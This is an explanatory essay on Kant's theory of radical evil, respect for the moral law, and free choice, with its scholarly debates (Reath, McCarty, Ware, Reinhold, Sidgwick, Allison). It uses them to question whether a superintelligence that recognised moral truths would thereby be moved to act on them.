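# Radical evil and the gap between recognizing the moral law and obeying it in Kant

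## The question and the Kantian terms it needs

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) based his moral theory on the claim that morality is a demand of reason itself, and so holds for anyone who can reason. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he added that all human beings recognize what morality requires and feel its pull, yet freely rank it below self-love. He called this moral condition "radical evil." Many readers have found it hard to reconcile with his view that morality is a demand of reason.

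The two claims together bear on a hope some people have about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. These people hope that there are moral truths reason can find, that a superintelligence would find them, and that finding them would move it to act on them.

Kant seems to offer the strongest support for this hope. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he insisted that the command not to lie is valid "not merely for human beings", and that the ground of such a command lies in concepts of pure reason, not in human nature or circumstances. A rational being with an alien body and no human upbringing would not be exempt. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he extended the moral law to all finite beings that have reason and will, and even to God, "the supreme intelligence".

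The hope also requires reason to have some force of its own, and Kant held that it does. Pure reason, he wrote, is "practical of itself alone", meaning that it can determine what a person does without a prior desire. On the contrasting view usually associated with David Hume, reason serves the passions by showing people how to get what they already want, so discovering what is right or wrong would not move someone who had no prior desire to do right.

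The difficulty starts with Kant's view that ordinary people need no science or philosophy to know what honesty and goodness require, and have as good a chance of judging rightly as any philosopher. If so, humans have already found the moral truth, as it is hoped machines will, and Kant's 1793 book describes how they live with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* points out that the condition he describes there is perfectly compatible with accepting morality's requirements, provided that they do not get in the way of what one wants.

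Kant had addressed the problem earlier, in a footnote to the Groundwork (1785). There he recalled a letter in which Johann Georg Sulzer, a member of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, asked why teachings about virtue accomplish so little, even when they are rationally convincing. Kant blamed the teachers, who had tried to strengthen the thought of duty by adding every other inducement they could find, and so had spoiled it. Eight years later he instead blamed the free choice of the people who had learned the lesson.

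### The works, their page numbers and the word "evil"

Ware's *Kant on Freedom* (2023) dates the *Groundwork*, Kant's search for the supreme principle of morality, to 1785 and the *Critique of Practical Reason* to 1788. The essay "On the Radical Evil of Human Nature" followed in 1792, and Kant made it part of the *Religion* the next year. The *Metaphysics of Morals*, which contains some of his tidiest definitions, came out in 1797. Ware argues that Kant held one view of freedom throughout, though the order of publication can make the 1792 essay look like a change of mind that Kant took back in 1797.

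According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Religion* (2004), Kant originally planned the *Religion* as a series of essays on Christian doctrines, but the Prussian censors refused permission to print the second. Because they applied different rules to books and articles, he combined the essays into one book and made sure it was assessed as philosophy rather than theology. The book was published, but in October 1794 the court of King Frederick William II reprimanded him for his writings on Christianity, and Kant promised not to lecture or publish on religion.

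Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the German Academy edition, the *Akademie-Ausgabe*, because those numbers stay the same across translations. For example, 6:36 means volume 6, page 36. The *Groundwork* is in volume 4, the *Critique of Practical Reason* in volume 5, and both the *Religion* and the *Metaphysics of Morals* in volume 6.

Kant uses "evil" (*Böse*) for moral badness at any scale, though English readers tend to associate the word with massacres. German has a separate word, *Übel*, for harm or misfortune. At 4:402–403 Kant considers someone in a tight spot who makes a promise without meaning to keep it, and he calls such a departure from duty "quite certainly evil", so even a small lie about money counts. "Radical" comes from the Latin for "root" and doesn't mean extreme here. Kant's thought is that this evil lies at the root of a person's other choices.

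### Laws, maxims and what moves people

A maxim is the principle on which a person actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives its general form: in circumstances of a certain type, I will do a certain kind of thing to bring about a certain end. Two shortened examples are "I keep promises when it is easy" and one that Kant uses, the resolve to let no injury pass unavenged. Someone with Kant's example as a maxim can see that it would not work as a law for everyone and still keep it.

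The moral law is the principle that one act only on maxims one could will as universal law. The *Critique of Practical Reason* illustrates this test with a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. He is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it, so he could safely keep the money. Kant has him ask whether there could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit which nobody can prove was made. Under such a law people would stop making deposits, so there would be none to deny. The maxim would therefore defeat itself as a law, and the man may not act on it.

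The moral law takes the form of a command, the categorical imperative, for beings who might disobey it. "Categorical" means that the command does not depend on any aim the person happens to have. A hypothetical imperative does depend on such an aim. An example is the advice to work and save in youth so as not to go short in old age. The advice is sound, but Kant notes that it does not bind someone who expects other resources or does not expect to grow old. The man with the deposit cannot escape his duty in the same way, by saying that he has no interest in being honest.

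An incentive is whatever can move a will to act. Kant's German term is *Triebfeder*, the word for the mainspring of a clock, which older translations often render as "motive". Someone who hands in a lost wallet may have several incentives at once: she hopes for a reward, she has noticed a camera, and she thinks the money belongs to somebody else. Kant's use of the word changed slightly. At 4:400 he contrasts the will's incentive, which comes from experience, with its formal principle, which comes from reason. By 1788 he counts the moral law itself as an incentive, which acts on human beings through a feeling he calls respect.

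Most other incentives are inclinations. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant defines an inclination as a habitual desire. The wish for coffee at four every afternoon is an example. In a note at 4:413, he adds that inclination always reveals a need. Inclinations can also be good-natured. Kant includes the warmth of people who delight in making others happy. He thinks their kindness is amiable but denies that it has moral worth when inclination is its only motive.

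By "self-love" Kant means acting to satisfy one's inclinations or to secure one's own happiness. He gives the example of a man who returns an instructive book unread, though he will never be able to get it again, so as not to miss a hunt. The same man turns away a beggar, whom he would normally enjoy helping, because he has only enough money in his pocket for the theatre. Each time, he compares how much pleasure he can expect from his options. The principle is the same whether the pleasure is refined or coarse, so self-love covers much more than the English word "selfishness". There is nothing wrong with wanting to be happy, and Kant says that every finite rational being necessarily wants this.

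### Willing, and beings who need commands

Kant uses "will" for two things. The lawgiving will (*Wille*) is practical reason itself, the source of the law. The power of choice (*Willkür*) is the capacity to adopt maxims and act on them. Suppose a driver scrapes a parked car at night, judges that he ought to leave a note, and drives off. The judgment belongs to his lawgiving will, and the driving off belongs to his power of choice. Both are his own, since nobody else imposed the standard on him and, according to Kant, impulses like his wish to avoid the bill influence human choice without determining it.

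Only a finite rational being, one that has needs and inclinations as well as reason, can recognize the moral law and fail to obey it. At 4:412–414, Kant contrasts such a being with one whose reason determines its will without exception. The second being would do whatever it recognized as good, and Kant calls its will holy. A holy will is under the moral law as much as any other, but "ought" does not apply to it because its willing already necessarily agrees with the law. A faint everyday likeness is a mother who loves reading to her child at bedtime and doesn't need to be told to do it. In a holy will, though, the agreement would extend to every duty, could never lapse, and would not depend on a liking that might fade.

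Human beings are in the other position. A commuter who knows she should buy a ticket, but sees that the barrier is open, is also inclined not to buy one, so for her the law is a command. But the definition refers to needs rather than to the human species, so it applies to any rational being that wants things it may lack.

Kant writes at 4:414 that an imperative addresses a will that does not do an action simply because the action is good. The person may not know that the action is good, or may know it and still have maxims contrary to it. A shopkeeper who overcharges a customer through bad arithmetic has the first problem, which a better calculator would solve, while one who overcharges on purpose has the second. Greater intelligence clearly helps with ignorance. The hope about superintelligence depends on whether it also helps with deliberate wrongdoing, which is much less clear.

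### Three senses of being moved by morality

The hope ends with the claim that finding moral truth would "move" the finder, and "move" can mean at least three things. A variation on Kant's example of a borrower shows the difference. At 4:422, a man in distress considers promising to repay a loan, though he knows he will never be able to. Kant gives him "conscience enough" to ask whether this is right. In the variation, a man borrowed 500 euros from a friend on a handshake. He now has the money and knows he should repay it, but he would also like to spend it on a trip, and the friend has no proof of the loan.

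The debtor may have some moral motive. The thought of the debt bothers him, and he has stopped answering his friend's calls. He would gladly repay if it required no sacrifice. But his discomfort may be too slight to make him repay unless his friend also threatens to tell everyone they know.

A stronger claim is that his moral motive is sufficient, meaning that the thought that he owes the money could by itself move him to repay it, without help from fear for his reputation or fondness for his friend. A motive can be sufficient in this sense even if he doesn't act on it and books the trip instead. Kant gives the example of a man whose prince orders him, on pain of immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honourable person (5:30). The man might not venture to say whether he would refuse, but he must admit without hesitation that he could, and he knows that he could because he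 knows that he ought to.

In the strongest case, the moral motive outweighs every competing motive. The borrower repays, and he would have repaid even if he had wanted the trip twice as much or if the friend had forgotten the loan. If a man repays because this year's trip looked dull, his moral motive has outweighed only a weak desire, so he can't be relied on to repay when a trip appeals to him more.

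A motive that prevails over every rival must be sufficient, and a sufficient motive is some motive, but a person can have some motive without its being sufficient, and a sufficient motive need not prevail. Much of the hope's appeal comes from overlooking this and moving from the plausible claim that anyone who sincerely grasps a duty feels something to the conclusion that they will do it. Kant accepts the claim but rejects the conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, people inevitably have respect for the moral law "even though we are not always moved by ...". He also thinks that the law is enough to act on, since a person who ought to do something can do it. But the hope requires a motive that comes first, and in the *Religion* he denies that the law comes first with human beings.

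Behaviour alone does not always reveal which kind of motive a person has. At 4:397 Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child. His customers are served honestly, but a fixed price is also good business where trade is brisk, and he may be honest only for that reason. Similarly, when the borrower repays the 500 euros on time, his friend still does not know whether he would have done so if the trip had been better.

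## Respect: how recognizing the law becomes a motive

The man who owes his friend 500 euros knows that he should repay the money. This knowledge has to become an incentive to affect what he does, and it isn't obvious how a thought about duty could do that. In lectures from the 1770s, Kant told his students that someone can judge an action to be good and still be very far from doing it. He compared understanding how this judgement gains the power to move people to finding the philosopher's stone, the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware, 2014) suggests that Kant may have found the explanation in 1788 without knowing it.

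In the chapter on incentives in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:71–89), Kant writes that human reason cannot solve the problem of how a law can directly determine a will. He thinks he can show only the effect the law must have on the mind when it serves as an incentive (5:72). The main effect is the feeling he calls respect.

### From the law to the feeling

In an example close to one of Kant's own (5:161), an accountant blames a colleague she dislikes for an error in the books, then discovers that the error was hers. Nobody else will ever find out. Vanity, self-interest and her dislike of the colleague all count against admitting it.

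The process starts with a judgement. She sees that she ought to confess, without asking whether confessing would suit her. Kant describes this as the law determining the will directly "in the judgement of reason" (5:78), but making this judgement does not guarantee that she will confess.

The judgement conflicts with her wish to keep her reputation and avoid an awkward conversation. Kant argues that all inclinations rest on feeling, so a person must also feel whatever checks them, and this feeling will be a kind of pain (5:73). He remarks that this is the first and perhaps only case in which we can work out without consulting experience that a thought must bring pleasure or displeasure.

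Kant then distinguishes two things that the law checks, self-love and self-conceit. Self-love in this passage means fondness for oneself. It is natural and active before anyone thinks about morality, and reason merely limits it to what the law allows. The accountant may go on wanting a good name, provided she doesn't keep it by letting someone else take the blame. Kant calls self-love within this limit "rational self-love". But reason "strikes down" self-conceit altogether.

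Kant describes self-conceit as satisfaction with oneself, a claim to worth that doesn't depend on having acted rightly (5:73), and as self-love that sets itself up as a law (5:74). The accountant shows only self-love if she dreads the embarrassment, but she shows self-conceit if she thinks her embarrassment exempts someone in her position from apologizing to someone like him. The two descriptions fit together because a person who gives her own wishes the authority of law claims an importance she hasn't earned.

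It is less clear why people do this. Kant says only that the objects of desire present themselves to us first, and that the self which has these desires pushes its claims as if it were the whole self. Ware compares the result to the illusion that makes the moon look larger near the horizon, even to an astronomer who knows better. People feel their wants before they reflect on morality, and go on feeling them afterwards. The wants are therefore prominent when people deliberate, and people mistake this prominence for authority. Kant used the moon to illustrate errors in metaphysics, and Ware extends the comparison to self-conceit. It helps to explain how people could be responsible for a mistake that they are all prone to make.

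When the accountant compares her pretensions with the law, she feels humbled, as Kant thinks everyone who makes the comparison must. This negative effect also has a positive one, because Kant holds that whatever reduces the obstacles to an activity furthers the activity (5:79). He has in mind something like a pair of scales, where taking a weight out of one pan makes the other relatively heavier. Once her self-conceit has collapsed, the thought that she ought to confess carries more weight in her judgement, and she feels this as esteem for the law. Because the law comes from her own reason, the feeling also has something elevating in it, which Kant calls self-approbation (5:81).

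The scales analogy does not show that the law can motivate us, because it assumes that the law already has weight. If the law's pan were empty, removing the weight of inclination from the other pan would not make it sink. Kant more or less admits this when he says that humiliation reveals only the resistance to our inclinations and not the force of the law as an incentive (5:78–79). He relies on what he thinks he showed earlier in the book, that pure reason can determine the will.

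Kant's description of respect between people is easier to recognize. When he meets a humble, plain man who is more upright than he is, he writes, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not", however high he holds his head to remind the man of his own higher rank (5:76–77). Strictly speaking, he respects the law, and the man's example shows him that people can obey it. He notes that we feel this respect reluctantly and look for faults in the other person to lighten the burden, sometimes even when that person is dead. People try to escape the law in a similar way, by treating it as advice about their own interests.

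People cannot help feeling respect for the moral law, but they can still fail to act on it. Kant says that the voice of reason makes "even the boldest sinner tremble" (5:80), and that duty gains "reluctant reverence (though not always obedience)" (5:86).

### Why the feeling has to come second

In this account, the feeling of respect always follows recognition of the law. Kant had already insisted on that order in a footnote to the *Groundwork* (titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in an older English translation). He writes that other feelings come to us through outside influence and amount to inclination or fear, while respect is "self-wrought by a rational concept" (4:401).

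This order sets Kant apart from the British philosophers Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson, who held that people have a moral sense. On the common reading of Hutcheson, someone who sees an unselfish act feels a particular pleasure and judges the act virtuous because of it. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, thinks that this reading is inaccurate but that Kant shared it. The young Kant had some sympathy with the theory. In a 1762 essay, he praised Hutcheson and left open whether reason or feeling supplies the first principles of morality. By about 1772, he was writing in his notes that moral feeling follows the moral concept and does not produce it.

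Kant argues in the *Critique* that a thief can feel pangs of conscience only if he already thinks it matters whether he steals (5:38). The thief must be "at least half honest" to have the feeling at all, so he can't have learned that theft is wrong by feeling bad about it.

This argument works well against the idea that people do right for the sake of a good conscience, but less well against Hutcheson, who, as Kolomý notes, also argued against that idea. A defender of the moral sense could say that the thief's distress is itself his perception of the wrong, with no earlier judgement behind it. Kant answered in 1797 that pleasure and displeasure are merely subjective and supply no knowledge of anything (6:400).

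Kant also put the law first because it must hold for everyone with reason and a will, so its validity can't depend on a pleasure that some of them may not feel. Some people are sympathetic by temperament and feel others' needs almost as their own, but Kant says that he cannot assume such a want in every rational being, "not at all in God" (5:34). A duty that rested on sympathy would not bind anyone who lacked it.

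### The man and the gallows

Kant's best-known illustration of what recognizing the moral law gives a person has two parts (5:30). In the first, a man claims that his lust is irresistible whenever he has the opportunity to satisfy it. Kant asks whether he could control himself if there were a gallows outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had finished. He obviously could. In the second, his prince orders him to give false testimony, under threat of the same death.

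In the first half of the example, the man gives up an hour's pleasure because his desire to live is stronger, and a follower of Hume could explain his restraint without mentioning morality. That explanation no longer works after the prince's order, because the man's love of life now gives him a reason to lie. His only remaining reason to believe he could refuse is that he thinks he ought to. Kant adds that without the moral law, the man would never have known that he was free.

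He can't foresee his own choice. Thinking harder about morality would not help him, since he has no doubts about it.

Kant's example does not refute a sceptic who says that the man is wrong about himself and could only lie when the time came. The example shows how people judge, and people can misjudge their own powers. Even if the man refused and was hanged, that would not settle the matter, because Kant holds that even the sharpest self-examination cannot exclude a secret impulse of self-love behind an apparently dutiful act (4:407). But he thinks that people deciding what to do have to regard themselves as free, whatever an observer might say about them.

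Kant's comparison with chemistry has the same limits (5:92–93). If a chemist adds alkali to lime dissolved in hydrochloric acid, the acid leaves the lime and combines with the alkali. Likewise, if we present the moral law to a man who could gain by lying, his reason "at once forsakes the advantage" and sides with truthfulness. But Kant specifies that the man is otherwise honest, or imagines himself to be, and that his reason does this in judging what he ought to do. He may still tell the lie. In the *Groundwork*, even the worst villain wishes he were honest and kind when he sees examples of people who are, and the moral law is for him "a law whose authority he recognizes while transgressing it" (4:455).

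### Beings who feel no respect

Respect is how the law moves people, but Kant holds that God is reliably good without feeling it. Respect is an effect on feeling, so it presupposes sensibility, the capacity for pleasure, pain and desire that comes with being finite. A being without sensibility feels no respect because it has no inclinations for the law to check and no conceit for it to deflate (5:76). For the same reason, Kant denies that God has incentives, interests or maxims, which belong only to beings that need something to impel them because something in them resists (5:79).

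No creature can reach God's position through practice. A creature always depends on other things for its contentment, so it can never be entirely free of desires that might tempt it (5:84). The most it can achieve is virtue, which Kant describes as a moral disposition in struggle.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English version of part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines moral feeling as the susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. Nobody can have a duty to acquire this feeling, because someone without it could not become conscious of any duty (6:399). People can only cultivate the moral feeling they already have. A man who had none would be "morally dead", and his humanity would dissolve "as it were by chemical laws" into mere animality (6:400).

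Neither God nor the morally dead man feels respect for the law, but the man still has appetites. He has lost the susceptibility to being moved by pure practical reason, which alone could restrain those appetites for the law's sake. So we cannot tell how a being will act just from its lack of respect. We would also need to know whether it has needs or aims that could conflict with the law.

Kant asserts that no human being is completely without moral feeling. He bases this on his view that the feeling is part of what makes someone capable of having duties, not on observation of human beings. A person who really lacked it would not be a counterexample, because that person would no longer count as a moral being. Similarly, he thinks that when people say a man has no conscience, they mean that he ignores it (6:400).

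The moral feeling Kant describes in 1797 may not be the respect he describes in 1788, since in 1797 he gives the two separate headings. Kolomý argues that they are the same. On this reading, Kant was working through four things that earlier writers had treated as the basis of virtue, and he had little to add under the last, self-esteem, because he had already explained respect. Kolomý concedes that some of Kant's wording doesn't fit. But in the *Religion*, too, Kant identifies moral feeling with the susceptibility to respect, which he connects there with the predisposition to personality.

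### Whether the feeling does any of the moving

Scholars broadly agree that, for Kant, people who recognize the law also feel something, but they disagree about whether the feeling helps produce the action. Intellectualists hold that recognizing the law is enough to move a person and that the feeling is a by-product. Andrews Reath, whom Ware treats as the most forceful of them, argues that the practical side of respect motivates the person, while the feeling is its effect on the person's sensible tendencies. On this view, the accountant confesses because she grasps that she ought to, and the sting is merely how that recognition feels to someone with her vanity.

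Some of Kant's sentences support Reath. In the footnote at 4:401, Kant uses "respect" for the law's immediate determination of the will and the consciousness of that determination. At 5:76 he says that respect is not an incentive to morality but morality itself, considered as an incentive. At 5:71 he warns that an action has only "legality", outward conformity to the law, if the law needs a prior feeling to move the will.

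If Reath is right that feeling does not motivate us to follow the moral law, a being that understood the law but could not feel might still act on it.

Affectivists, among them Richard McCarty and Jeanine Grenberg, accept that recognition comes first but think it moves people through the feeling it produces. In McCarty's version, this feeling can vary in strength, which gives a simple explanation of why the accountant keeps quiet. She feels respect, but she feels the pull of her reputation more strongly.

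The affectivists have the better textual argument. Kant writes that the law produces "a feeling conducive to the influence of the law on the will" (5:75), which suggests that the feeling is more than a by-product. (Ware quotes a translation in which the law influences the person's "sensibility". An older translation has "morality", but the helpful feeling appears in both.) In 1797 Kant adds that every choice passes from the thought of a possible action to the deed through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and that people have a duty to strengthen their moral feeling (6:399), which would have little point if the feeling had no effect. The warning at 5:71 doesn't count against this, because the feeling Kant excludes there must exist before the law can work, whereas respect comes afterwards.

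Sargentis (2012) argues in *Moral Motivation in Kant* that if the feeling moves people, then moral knowledge does not, and that Kant is therefore an externalist, for whom "knowledge is one thing and motivation is another". Most commentators consider him an internalist. Sargentis relies partly on the lectures about the philosopher's stone, in which Kant says that the understanding can judge but that its motives cannot outweigh those of sensibility. Those lectures date from about a decade before the *Groundwork*, but Sargentis argues that Kant remained an externalist in his mature works.

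Whether Kant counts as an internalist depends on the definition. Sargentis counts someone as an internalist only if they think that moral judgements provide sufficient motivation by themselves. A more modest version of motivational internalism holds that whoever sincerely judges an act to be required is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Human beings, as Kant describes them, would satisfy the modest version, because he thinks that respect is inseparable from the idea of the law in every finite rational being (5:80). But on the affectivist reading, they satisfy it only because they can feel. A being that had its own aims and understood the law but felt nothing would have no moral incentive.

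Ware accepts that the feeling is necessary but thinks both sides have missed a difficulty. Even if reason can produce feelings, they may be the wrong kind to explain why anyone acts from duty. He imagines a driver who wants to speed, sees a police officer and slows down. The driver is annoyed, but the annoyance can't be why he slows down, because it comes after he has decided to. If respect were only the pain of not getting what one wants, it would also come too late to motivate anyone.

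Ware's solution depends on the difference between self-love and self-conceit. The pain of restricted self-love is like the driver's annoyance, but humiliation is a reproach for something the person has done, namely giving her inclinations an authority they never had. When she sees this, she also sees that she was free to withhold that authority, and so can act independently of her inclinations. This discovery brings a pleasure that Ware calls self-respect, and that pleasure moves her to act. The humbling and elevating feelings are both about her own rational nature. This fits well with Kant's confession case, in which admitting the wrong hurts at first, and then the law "finds readier access through the respect for ourselves" (5:161).

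Ware acknowledges the objection that hardly anyone can remember being humbled by the moral law and then uplifted by their own rational nature. He replies that Kant is working out what moral experience must be like for any rational being that can feel, not reporting what particular people experience. This protects the account from counterexamples, but it also means that ordinary experience supports it less. Ware also thinks that people can criticize themselves before the law only because they have first overvalued their happiness. A being that had never done so would have nothing to feel humbled about, and it is hard to see how it could come to feel respect in this way.

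Jörg Noller has recently tried to end the dispute by arguing that intellectualists and affectivists are both right. In *Jenseits von Affektivismus und Intellektualismus* (2022), he argues that respect is a structure of the will with a rational and an emotional dimension, and in *Kant on Respect (Achtung)* (2025) he defends the same position across Kant's major works. This fits the footnote at 4:401, where Kant calls respect both a consciousness of the law and a feeling, and it fits the accountant, in whom the judgement and the sting come together. It helps less with a being that has only the rational dimension. Such a being would not have respect in Noller's full sense, but Reath and McCarty disagree about whether its understanding alone could move it, and Noller's account doesn't settle that.

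In *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being*, Pinzan questions whether a finite being could fully understand the law without feeling. He distinguishes being aware of the law as a principle of reason from recognizing its authority over one's own desires, and argues that finite beings need the feeling of respect to recognize that authority. His best evidence is Kant's claim that a person must have respect for the law within himself to conceive of duty at all (6:403). But Kant also says that moral feeling supplies no knowledge (6:400) and does not serve for judging actions (5:76). Pinzan can reply that people learn nothing about the action from the feeling, only how they themselves stand to the law. If he is right, a finite being without feeling might apply the test of universal law flawlessly, as a tone-deaf person might learn to mark wrong notes in a score, and still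 not see why the result should override any of its desires.

### What Kant said could not be explained

None of these readings explains how a thought produces the feeling, and Kant didn't think that anyone could. He grants in the *Groundwork* that a being with senses can will what reason prescribes only if reason can cause it to feel pleasure in doing its duty (4:460). But we learn what causes what only from experience, and experience connects only one object of experience with another. Here we experience the effect, a feeling, but not the supposed cause, pure reason working through mere ideas. He concludes that it is "quite impossible" for human beings to explain how and why morality interests them.

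Kant regards this as the same problem as explaining how freedom is possible (4:459). To explain something is to bring it under laws of nature, and a free act, as he conceives it, does not follow from such laws. He can therefore only defend the idea that reason moves people against those who say it is impossible. They are also claiming to know about causes beyond experience, and Kant thinks he can show that they don't have this knowledge either.

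Kant does claim to know that the moral law interests us because it is valid for us, and not the other way around. It is valid for us because it has its source in our own reason (4:460–461).

This limits what anyone can infer about rational beings other than humans. Kant says that respect accompanies the idea of the law in every finite rational being, but his argument assumes a being whose will the law already determines and whose inclinations it already checks. For human beings, he appeals to what they find when they deliberate, as the man before the gallows does. He offers no theory of how reason causes feeling, so we could not work out from how an unfamiliar mind was made whether it would feel respect. We would have only its behaviour and its reports to go on.

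## Free choice: why no motive settles an action by itself

The accountant who sees that she ought to confess, and feels respect for the law that requires it, may still say nothing. Most people would blame her, but Kant's account of freedom in the *Groundwork* makes it hard to see how they could be right.

Kant opens the third part of the book by describing the will as the kind of causality that living beings have insofar as they are rational (4:446). A will is free if it can act without outside causes determining it. But every cause works according to some law, so a free will can't be lawless. Since its law doesn't come from outside, the will must give itself this law, and Kant thinks only the moral law fits this description. He concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are "one and the same" (4:447).

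It seems to follow that the accountant would have confessed if she had acted freely. Since she kept quiet, something else must have determined her action, presumably her dread of embarrassment. In that case she is no more to blame than someone knocked into a stranger by a gust of wind.

Kahn (2014), in *Freedom, Morality, and the Propensity to Evil*, finds the same problem in Kant's remarks about the villain who wishes he were honest (4:454–455). The villain necessarily wills what he ought to do insofar as he belongs to the world of reason, and natural causes drive him insofar as he belongs to the world of the senses, so he does not seem able to choose wrongly in either world.

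### Reinhold, Sidgwick and the blameless scoundrel

Karl Leonhard Reinhold, an early popularizer of Kant, raised this problem in 1792 against another follower of Kant, C. C. E. Schmid. Schmid held that only moral acts are free, and that people act wrongly when something keeps their reason from taking effect. Reinhold replied that good and bad acts would then both depend on "the presence or absence of such an obstacle" (trans. Walsh 2020, *The Fact of Freedom*). Whether the accountant confessed would depend on whether something blocked her reason, so she would deserve neither credit for confessing nor blame for keeping quiet.

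Walsh reconstructs Reinhold's own position as a reductio ad absurdum. The moral law binds us, so we are responsible for whether we follow it. If we were free only to follow it, nobody would be responsible for anything, as Schmid's theory shows, and the law would not bind us after all. So we must also be free to break it. Reinhold assumes that anyone bound by a law is responsible for how they respond to it. He doesn't defend this assumption, though it is hard to see what an obligation would be without it.

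In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick directs the objection at Kant himself and argues that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses without noticing. People have more "good" or "rational" freedom the more reason guides them, which is why we call someone a slave of appetite but never a slave of reason. "Neutral" freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, which people exercise as fully in choosing evil as in choosing good. Kant needs neutral freedom when he holds a thief responsible because the thief could have refrained from stealing. He needs good freedom when he says that a free will acts according to a law of its own.

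Sidgwick thinks Kant has to give up either neutral freedom or good freedom. If freedom is neutral, the scoundrel expresses himself in his bad life as much as the saint does in his good one, and Kant loses the stirring idea that people realize their true selves by obeying the moral law. If freedom is good freedom, Kant keeps that idea but can no longer hold the scoundrel responsible.

Sidgwick concedes that a will "under" moral laws, in the line at 4:447, could mean either a will that follows them or a will that they bind even when it disobeys, as traffic laws bind people who speed. He relies more on passages in which Kant equates the will with practical reason, because reason could hardly choose against itself.

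### Separating the law from the choice

Kant answered by separating the lawgiving will from the power of choice. In *K.L. Reinhold's Account of Free Will in Relation to Kant's Religion*, Walsh (2023) writes that this distinction first appeared in print in the 1792 essay on radical evil, along with Kant's first explicit treatment of free immoral action. Walsh thinks the arguments among Kant's followers probably prompted both. Kant owned several of the books from those arguments, including Schmid's. He can't have taken the idea from Reinhold's volume, which came out six months after the essay.

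In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that the lawgiving will is neither free nor unfree, because it only gives laws. The power of choice alone can be free, since it adopts the maxims on which people act (6:226). The accountant can therefore freely keep quiet, even though she knows through her own reason that she ought to confess.

Kant can now blame the scoundrel, but he can no longer say that nature determines the scoundrel's actions. He can still keep part of the idea that Sidgwick thought he would lose. Formosa (2007), in *Kant on the Radical Evil of Human Nature*, points out that people who adopt evil maxims act freely but not autonomously. Autonomy in Kant's sense means acting on the law of one's own reason, and the scoundrel freely chooses to follow his desires instead.

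Kant complicates this account in the same 1797 passage by denying that we can define free choice as the ability to choose for or against the law. Reinhold had defined it that way, and Walsh reports that Reinhold was apparently shocked. Kant argues that we know only from experience that people sometimes choose against the law, and that going against one's own reason is a kind of inability. Similarly, nobody would define the ability to add as the ability to get sums right or wrong, though everyone who can add sometimes gets them wrong. The analogy is limited, because the accountant didn't stay silent by mistake.

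In *On a Supposed Solution to the Reinhold/Sidgwick Problem*, Courtney Fugate denies that the 1797 text solves the problem. As Kahn describes his view, the solution lies in Kant's conception of evil as making an exception of oneself to a law whose authority one accepts. Kahn replies that redefining evil cannot help, because if people are responsible only for free acts, and only moral acts are free, then nobody is responsible for evil. Kahn thinks that Kant's earlier books sometimes run into Sidgwick's problem and that the *Religion* avoids it. That seems right, since the *Religion* requires only that people are free when they choose wrongly, and Kant can hold this without making it part of the definition of freedom.

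### The incorporation thesis

In the *Religion*, Kant argues that a free being can act on a desire without being controlled by it, because an incentive can determine the power of choice only insofar as the person "has incorporated it into his maxim" (6:23–24). Henry Allison named this claim the incorporation thesis in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990), and it has shaped most English-language work on the subject since. In a passage quoted in Viljanen's *Kant on Moral Agency* (2020), Allison explains that a desire "does not of itself constitute a reason for acting". It becomes a reason only when the person adopts a rule of satisfying it, and the desire does not cause the person to adopt that rule.

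The man in the earlier example owes his friend 500 euros and wants to spend it on a trip. According to the incorporation thesis, his wish for the trip cannot move him until he treats it as a good enough reason, however strong it is compared with the thought of the debt. In treating it as one, he commits himself to a more general principle, such as "I repay debts unless I would rather spend the money".

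The debtor needn't state his maxim to himself or decide on it beforehand. Formosa discusses a man who buys nails to build a house because he needs shelter for the winter. The man may not be thinking of any of this at the shop, but his purchase makes sense only if he is committed to some such aim. In the same way, the debtor's actions show his maxim.

A person must incorporate the moral law into a maxim too. Everyone has what Kant calls the predisposition to personality, the capacity to feel respect for the law as a sufficient incentive. But this feeling doesn't make anyone good, since a person can acquire a good character only by taking the feeling up into a maxim (6:27).

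The thesis also limits how much the strength of a feeling can explain. McCarty's explanation was that the accountant cares more about her reputation than about the law. If Kant is right, this cannot be the whole explanation, because she must also have chosen to act on the stronger feeling.

Kant offers little argument for the thesis beyond an appeal to freedom. Formosa thinks this is enough, because the thesis describes how we have to see people when we regard them as free. It also fits how decisions look to the person making them. The debtor cannot wait to find out which of his desires is strongest, because waiting would itself be a decision to let them settle the matter. But like the gallows example, this would not persuade a sceptic who thinks people are wrong about themselves.

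### Why failing to do right is something one does

Kant uses the thesis to argue that failing to follow the moral law always involves adopting an incentive that opposes it. The law is always an incentive for human beings, so if it doesn't determine what someone does in a case it covers, a contrary incentive must have done so. But an incentive can do this only if the person has taken it into their maxim. In doing so, they also take the departure from the law into their maxim (6:24).

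Kant puts the point algebraically in a footnote (6:22n). He represents good as *a*. Something that isn't good may merely lack any ground of goodness, which he writes as 0, or it may have a real ground of the opposite, −*a*. Pleasure, indifference and pain are related in the same way, since someone who feels no pleasure may be either indifferent or in pain.

Suppose that a woman leaves her ring on a windowsill and a magpie carries it off. The moral law is no incentive for a magpie. Its behaviour doesn't agree with the law, but nothing in the bird was working towards agreement, so this is a mere lack, 0. (The same would be true of a rational being for whom the law was no incentive, if there could be one.)

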